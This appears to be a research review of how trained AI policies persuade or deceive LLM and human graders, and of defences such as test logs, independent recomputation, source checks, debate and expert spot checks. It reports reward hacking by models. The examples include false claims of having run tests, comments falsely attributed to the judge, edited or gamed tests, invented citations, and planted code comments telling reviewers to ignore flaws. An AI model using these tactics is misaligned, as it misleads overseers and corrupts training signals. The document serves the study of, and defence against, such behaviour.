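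### Plain explanations mislead as much as rhetoric

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* that removing rhetoric from the text would probably not help protect judges from persuasion. They showed each of 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, such as a reading from a chart or a medical scan, and asked whether the answer was correct. They kept the answer fixed and changed only the accompanying explanation.

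GPT-5.4 mini wrote three types of explanation: a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning produced along with the answer, and arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques. The main set had 96 wrong and 84 correct answers.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
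| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The persuasive arguments were no more effective than a plain justification. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each argument contained, and across the 41 techniques, that rating had zero correlation with the drop in rejections of wrong answers. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, cut these rejections by 15.2 percentage points, and a dense list of information, rated the least rhetorical, cut them by 14.4.

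Two controls suggest that an explanation persuaded judges only when it supported the particular answer. Empty text in the form of an explanation made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. A filter that removed every boast and emotional appeal would leave that support in place. Removing the explanation as well would make it impossible to grade tasks where the explanation is what the user asked for.

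Using signal detection theory, Cai and colleagues found that on average the judges became significantly more lenient, accepting any answer more readily, but not significantly worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This probably makes the effect less harmful in training than on a benchmark. If all eight answers in a GRPO group have explanations, subtracting the group's mean score cancels most of the leniency they share, so a policy gains only by explaining more convincingly than in its other attempts. A benchmark score has no such correction, so the leniency inflates it.

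On the main set, two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, although explanations did mislead Luna on a separate set of questions.

### Planted claims about code

Persuasion may fail when a judge can check a claim against the work beside it. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026), eight models reviewed 100 short programs, each with one security flaw. The tests added comments claiming that a security team had already audited the code or that another system made the flaw harmless. Some comments also told the models not to report the flaw.

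The comments made no significant difference to any model. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without them and 94% with them, and GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92%. The largest drop was about four points, and three models found more flaws with the comments than without. More elaborate comments, such as fabricated sign-offs by named reviewers and citations of real security standards, worked no better when tested on 30 of the programs.

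Thornton suggests that the models compare the comments with the code. Training on public code, where comments are often wrong, may also have led them to rely less on comments. Both explanations fit the results, though the study didn't test either directly.

The result does not rule out a drop of a few points, because with 100 programs, five additional misses would not have been statistically significant. The scoring also counted a flaw as found if the review contained certain keywords, so a reviewer could get credit for just repeating a comment's denial. An audit found one such case in 14. The comments were fixed in advance, but a policy in training could keep changing them.

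Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found much larger effects from information placed around the code. They gave eight models the same code with either reassuring or alarming context. Average susceptibility, based on the gap between the two versions, was 23.5% for a stated earlier verdict, 18.4% for the author's status and 33.2% for the wording of the task. The context changed how willing models were to report a flaw, but did not make them better at finding real ones.

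Several differences may explain why the two studies disagree. Thornton compared planted comments with no comments, while Shahriar and colleagues compared two opposite pushes, which makes the gap larger. Shahriar and colleagues also limited each explanation to ten words, which left little room for reasoning in the reply. Their context came with the task instead of inside the code, so the models may have treated it as more authoritative. A policy doesn't normally write the task, so it normally couldn't produce the 33.2% result. But if a harness copies the policy's own summary into the text surrounding the work, a false claim of an earlier approval could have more influence there than in a comment.

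### Human graders

People who grade by reading have the same weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained to predict human ratings grades the policy. In one task, the policy answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. People with access to the story then had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right.

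Training made the policy more convincing but barely more accurate. People's false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. The trained policy invented more convincing quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

Later work showed that this experiment was a poor guide to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The policy saw only the beginning of the story, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. They reran the version with the general reward model, but gave the policy and the reward model the full story, used a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then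 rose from 49% to 72% during training.

The missing story doesn't explain everything. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared, but their definition of reward hacking requires accuracy to fall. A policy that earns more reward while its accuracy stays near chance must be improving at something other than being right. They also didn't repeat the tests with people, so we don't know whether those answers would have been more misleading.

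In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the same critique, Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate a person who has too little time to check a long document. The dispute is therefore mostly about how often real graders are in that position. The two sets of results are consistent, because a grader that can't check an answer rewards whatever sounds right, and accuracy becomes worth learning when the grader can check it.

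There is now strong evidence that language models can write text that persuades people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for political positions in text conversations. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

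Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. When it was limited to messages of human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had since been coached. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

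A length cap would therefore remove some of a policy's advantage with human graders, but not its ability to persuade, since the limited AI was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The experiments measured changes in people's political opinions, not in how they grade answers, and didn't test LLM judges. Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later, but that wouldn't protect a grader, who scores answers immediately.

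### Whether a strong enough judge solves the problem

One objection is that a strong enough judge would be persuaded only by good answers. This is true of a perfect judge, which never scores a worse answer above a better one. Stronger judges also help in practice. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical rubrics, the policies gained much less from the stronger judge's mistakes than from the weaker one's.

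Persuasive explanations can lead judges to accept wrong answers even when they know the right ones. Cai and colleagues also tested 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly on their own, but persuasive explanations still lowered their rejection rate for the wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 percentage points. In the main set, telling judges to answer the question themselves before grading raised the rejection rate on average, but the benefit varied from judge to judge.

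A judge that has only the text can't verify some claims. Suppose a policy runs the tests in half of its attempts and always reports doing so. In the other half, it falsely claims to have run them one time in ten. A claim that the tests ran is then true 91% of the time (0.50 / 0.55), so a sensible judge gives credit for it. If training leads the policy to make the claim every time it skips the tests, the claim is true only half the time. A more intelligent judge still can't tell the true claims from the false ones, because the wording is identical.

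The judge could ignore the claim altogether, but then honest reports would get no credit either. The same trade-off arose with sceptical judges of web agents.

The policy's answers also change throughout training, so a judge that handles the starting policy well may do worse on more sophisticated mistakes later. Improving the judge is worthwhile, but the protection it gives comes from better judgement, not from isolation.

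### Weak tests and persuasion

Another objection is that code graders have the same problem. Test suites must also base their verdicts on the submission, and their coverage is imperfect, so some wrong patches pass. The four steps therefore apply to test suites almost unchanged.

Training on weak tests can even produce code that misleads people. In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a policy for passing only the two simplest tests of each programming problem. Students then checked its programs and could write and run their own tests. The share of wrong programs they accepted as correct rose from 29.6% before training to 47.9% after it, and the trained policy's wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. The programs were also harder to read after training. Chandna and colleagues note that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that a tight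 length limit may have encouraged dense code, but they doubt that this explains most of the effect.

Nothing the policy says about its code can change the result of a fair test run, so the run meets the noninterference standard for those statements, though not for what the code does. An LLM judge may take both into account, so either could cause an error in its verdict.

Fixes to a judge are also less reliable than fixes to a test suite. Once a new test fails a wrong program, it will keep failing that program no matter how the policy describes it. Adding a warning to a judge's prompt makes a mistake less likely, but a differently worded answer may still cause it.

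### Rules against self-praise

Developers can also penalize persuasion instead of trying to block it. The technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a judge that compares pairs of answers using several sets of criteria. Two of its rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not open with compliments to the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good or how well it meets the request.

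Such a rule can work against the pattern it names. If self-praise raises the score by δ on average, and the judge notices it with probability q and deducts c points, the policy's average gain is

δ − qc

Suppose self-praise adds 0.1 points and the penalty for it is 0.5. Self-praise then lowers the expected score if the judge notices it more than 20% of the time. A rule can therefore discourage a habit even if the judge enforces it poorly, as long as the penalty is large compared with the gain.

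Banning self-praise may help only a little, though. Null models that relied on self-praise alone scored close to zero on AlpacaEval 2.0, and in the study by Cai and colleagues, plain explanations misled judges as much as persuasive ones. A policy that stops calling its answer thorough can still give a plausible reason for a wrong conclusion. The judge can also penalise only the self-praise it recognises, so training favours wording that it misses.

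The Kimi K2 report acknowledges that its rules may favour answers that sound confident even when the matter is uncertain, because they also discourage disclaimers and hedging. This could make persuasion a bigger problem, since a wrong answer stated without doubt gives the judge less reason to look closely.

A narrower rule would penalise evaluations, such as calling a patch robust, but allow factual reports, such as saying that two tests failed. Users need those reports, but a false report that all the tests passed can be worded exactly like a true one, so a rule about wording can't separate them.

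## Giving the judge evidence that the policy did not write

The argument that isolation can't remove persuasion rests on the assumption that the judge has no outside check on the answer. If the harness shows the judge the test log, for example, the judge can tell a false claim that the tests passed from a true one. The answer may still influence the judge, but its claims have to fit evidence from another source.

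Giving the judge evidence works only if the policy can't write or select it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* and similar designs let the judge gather its own evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate apps and websites, describes two systems that differ on this point. In SmartSnap, the agent chooses which screenshots the judge sees, which gives the judge less to process but lets the agent leave out any that show a mistake. ProRe instead runs its own checks in the live app after the agent has finished.

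### Recomputing the answer

Running code gives the judge the most direct outside evidence about it. If a question has one right answer, the judge can solve the problem itself and compare the two answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that this works only if the judge's solution is independent of the answer it is grading.

Zhou had small Qwen3 models each answer GSM8K's school maths problems, judge their own answers without a reference, and train on those verdicts. The answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept the models' accuracy low. For the 4B model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou measured correctness with an exact-match check that was not used in the prompts or the reward.

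Telling the judge to solve each problem before comparing did little good, since it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted only 1.2%, even with the policy's answer still in view. If the judge works independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − a

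Here a is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. It was about 93%, so an independent judge would have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers. The 71.9% acceptance rate shows that the judge was copying the answers in front of it when it wrote its "own" solutions.

Zhou also used the commit-first verdict as the training reward, and the false-positive rate stayed at zero throughout. Adding more judges was much less effective. A committee of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

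The bound is less useful on harder problems. A judge that solves 40% of them could accept up to 60% of wrong answers, and it would reject most correct ones because it couldn't reproduce them. An essay has no single answer to match. A developer who knows the right answer can supply it as a reference, but judges given correct references still accepted empty answers in the training runs described earlier. Where answers have a fixed form, ordinary software should make the comparison.

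### Inspecting code and actions

A judge can also inspect the work instead of relying on the policy's description of it. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in folders where they could read and edit the tests. An LLM judge then received the problem and the final program, but not the agent's account of its work, and classified the program as a cheat, a partial shortcut or an honest attempt.

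GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cheats in programs from two agents, Codex and Claude Code, on problems with clear specifications. Held-out tests added little. Across three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were cheats, three were partial shortcuts, and four were honest programs that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts passed every test, including the held-out ones.

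The evidence for the judge is weaker than this suggests. There were only 12 confirmed cheats in the study's 308 programs, and about four of them were on the clear problems, based on the study's breakdown by type. People reviewed the programs that an automated method had flagged and spot-checked the others, so they may have missed cheats that no method detected. GPT-5 also missed two cheats on problems with faulty tests. It hadn't seen the tests, so code written to match a wrong expected answer looked like an honest mistake.

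*ImpossibleBench* provides many more known cheats, because any agent that passes its contradictory tests has cheated. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 served as monitors and searched records of agents' work for these cheats. They caught 86% to 89% of them on short, single-function problems. When the task was to fix bugs in large repositories, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

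In one of the missed cases, the monitor accepted the agent's explanation for code that did the opposite of what the task required. The task was to make Django, a web framework, use new names for two database settings in place of outdated ones. The agent first wrote code that preferred the new names. When the contradictory test failed, it reversed the preference and called this backward compatibility.

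The gap between the two studies' results doesn't show how much the agent's explanation matters, because the studies differ in several ways. The EvilGenie judge saw a single program with no explanation, while the ImpossibleBench monitors read longer records that included the agents' explanations. Within ImpossibleBench, though, the same monitors did much worse on larger tasks, where a judge has more to check and a false justification is harder to rule out.

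Inspection can be cheap enough to use in training. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded a web agent from recent screenshots, its tool calls, the website's responses and its final reply. A typical run needed 43,200 judgments, which cost about $545 in total, or 1.3 cents each. According to the survey of GUI agents, keeping such judges reliable under sustained training is still an open problem.

### Looking up sources

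When an answer makes factual claims, the judge can look for evidence on the web or in a document collection. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that use tools, describes systems that query legal documents or medical evidence before scoring. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which code execution and web search improved judges' labels, by amounts that varied by task. Those gains were in labelling fixed answers, not in training.

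In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested a training reward based on retrieved evidence. They saved up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance. During training, the harness selected the passages most relevant to each answer, and a Qwen3-32B model looked for contradictions between the passages and the answer. A single contradiction reduced the reward from 1 to 0.

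In long answers from an 8B policy, the all-or-nothing reward cut the rate of false claims by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The policy's AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4%. A reward based on the percentage of supported claims reduced false claims by less and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 22.8%. Chen and colleagues argue that partial credit lets a policy gain from changes in style that mislead the checker, and that an all-or-nothing reward gives it fewer ways to do so.

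The check looks only for contradictions, so an answer can earn full reward even if it invents a claim that none of the saved pages mention, or says almost nothing. Chen and colleagues limited such side effects by penalising large departures from the original model and stopping training if the score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

Research agents that cite their sources allow a more specific check. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward that first measures what share of an answer's citations match documents in a store of retrieved text. A judge then compares each claim with the cited passages and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines the two kinds of check as

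citation reward = 0.6 × content + 0.4 × format

If the format part works as it does in DR Tulu, an answer with ten valid citations that support nothing still earns 0.4. DeepRubric's judge also gives its top rating only to claims almost identical to the source, which encourages the policy to copy sentences instead of summarising them.

A policy may also search and cite without using what it finds. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this tool-call hacking and tests for it by corrupting the cited evidence. If the policy relies on that evidence, its confidence that the evidence is helpful should fall. A policy that is just as confident in the corrupted version probably wasn't using the original.

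The judge's tools can also fail. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a judge with live web search to find invented references. The searches became less reliable during the study, and the judge failed to confirm some real papers, which inflated the measured fabrication rates. A code grader can treat a missing result as a failure, but a source checker that does the same will penalize real citations whenever a database is down.

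### A literature summary with ten citations

Suppose a policy has to summarise the research on whether later school start times improve teenagers' grades. It writes 800 words with ten citations, each attached to one claim and one figure. Seven of the cited papers support their claims, although one citation gives the wrong year. Naboulsi treats such a slip as an ordinary error if the reference still identifies the intended paper. The other three have more serious problems:

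- one paper doesn't exist;
- one measured hours of sleep, not grades;
- one found a correlation, which the summary reports as an effect.

The summary also leaves out two large studies that found no improvement, and its conclusion is overstated. The table compares a fair score with the score the policy would get if it persuaded the judge wherever it could.

| Part of the score | Who or what checks it | Fair score | Score with persuasion |
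|---|---|---|---|
| Each paper exists (10 points) | Software searches publication databases | 9 | 9 |
| Each figure appears in its paper (20) | Software searches the paper's text | 18 | 18 |
| Each paper supports its claim (30) | Judge compares the claim with the paper | 21 | 27 |
| The main studies are all there (20) | Judge reads the summary | 10 | 20 |
| The conclusion is justified and clear (20) | Judge reads the summary | 10 | 20 |
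| Total | | 68 | 94 |

The mechanical checks account for 30 of the 100 points, and no wording can change their results. They catch the invented paper, which loses six points because the figure and supporting text are missing too. But they pass the sleep study and the correlation, since both papers exist and contain the quoted figures.

To recognise those two errors, the judge must know that sleep isn't the same as grades and that a correlation doesn't establish an effect. It can compare the claims with the papers' own words, so it should be harder to mislead than if it had only the summary. If it still misses both errors, the policy gains six points.

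The largest risk is in the last 40 points, where persuasion could add 20. Even if all ten citations were accurate, the policy could still mislead the judge by citing only favourable studies. A second model that hasn't seen the summary could reduce this risk by searching for the main studies and giving the judge a list. The judge could then easily see which two studies the summary left out. If this made the coverage score fully reliable, persuasion could add at most 16 points instead of 26.

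The scoring should also avoid rewarding the number of citations. Naboulsi trained a model to choose between answers using only surface features of their citations. It chose the output of post-trained models 86% of the time, mostly because they cited more, even though they also invented many more references. A policy trained on such a reward could gain more from adding citations than from reading the sources it already cites.

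### Independent critics and debate

A judge may overlook a weakness that another model would notice. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, and Kenton and colleagues found weaker effects when nothing was hidden from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters raised judges' accuracy by four percentage points, while training a single adviser did not produce a similar gain.

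Later work found that one good objection may be enough. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a coding or logic problem and another agreed or disagreed with the solution. In three of five pairings of models, the critic made the judge clearly more accurate than a single adviser did, and the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds had no measurable benefit.

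The critic didn't help in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking themselves when they had a critic. Among correct verdicts from gpt-oss-20b, the share that involved independent checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. A critic's objection is still just text, and a judge that accepts it unchecked is being persuaded by the critic instead of the policy.

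*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) compared human and LLM judges on little-known facts about science and technology. The human experiments involved 507 people. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among the LLM judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

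These experiments graded fixed answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate as the training reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to act as both a solver, which answered mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker, frozen judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's was 1 − r.

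Without the critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments falsely attributed to the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers themselves.

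The steadier accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. In early debate trials, though, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers capped its messages at 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply fixed much of this problem. A harness could also check the quotations with an ordinary text search.

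Preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. The single critique that worked for Elasky and colleagues may therefore be too weak in training, where the policy can learn which errors a fixed critic misses.

Other attempts at debate training have gone worse. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested a version in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and another estimates the probability that each is true. In theory, this makes it hard to hide an error in a complicated argument, but the models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, but they used models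 with only a billion parameters, so the models' small size may be part of the reason.

All of these training experiments used tasks with known answers, so the researchers could measure the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble separating sound arguments from persuasive ones on subjective tasks, which they leave for future work.

### Spot checks by experts

Experts can check answers that neither software nor a judge can settle, but they can check only a small share of them. They are most useful for measuring how often the judge is wrong. Naboulsi cites a study by Ren and colleagues in which specialists with PhDs labelled 300 solutions to science problems without seeing the automated verdicts. The automated detector, a majority vote of three models, missed 39% of the cheats that the experts confirmed.

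The sample has to include answers that the judge accepted. If experts review only flagged answers, they can count the false alarms but not the misses. With a random sample of n accepted answers, the chance of finding at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

where b is the share of accepted answers that are bad. If b is 1%, checking 300 answers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming that the experts recognise it. That takes time and access to the same evidence as the judge, since people who had only a few minutes to check a persuasive answer often accepted wrong ones.

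Experts also need to repeat the check as the policy's answers change. Three hundred expert labels are too few to be the main reward for a run that produces a million answers, but developers can use them to decide when to stop the run or to find the kinds of answer on which the judge needs better evidence.
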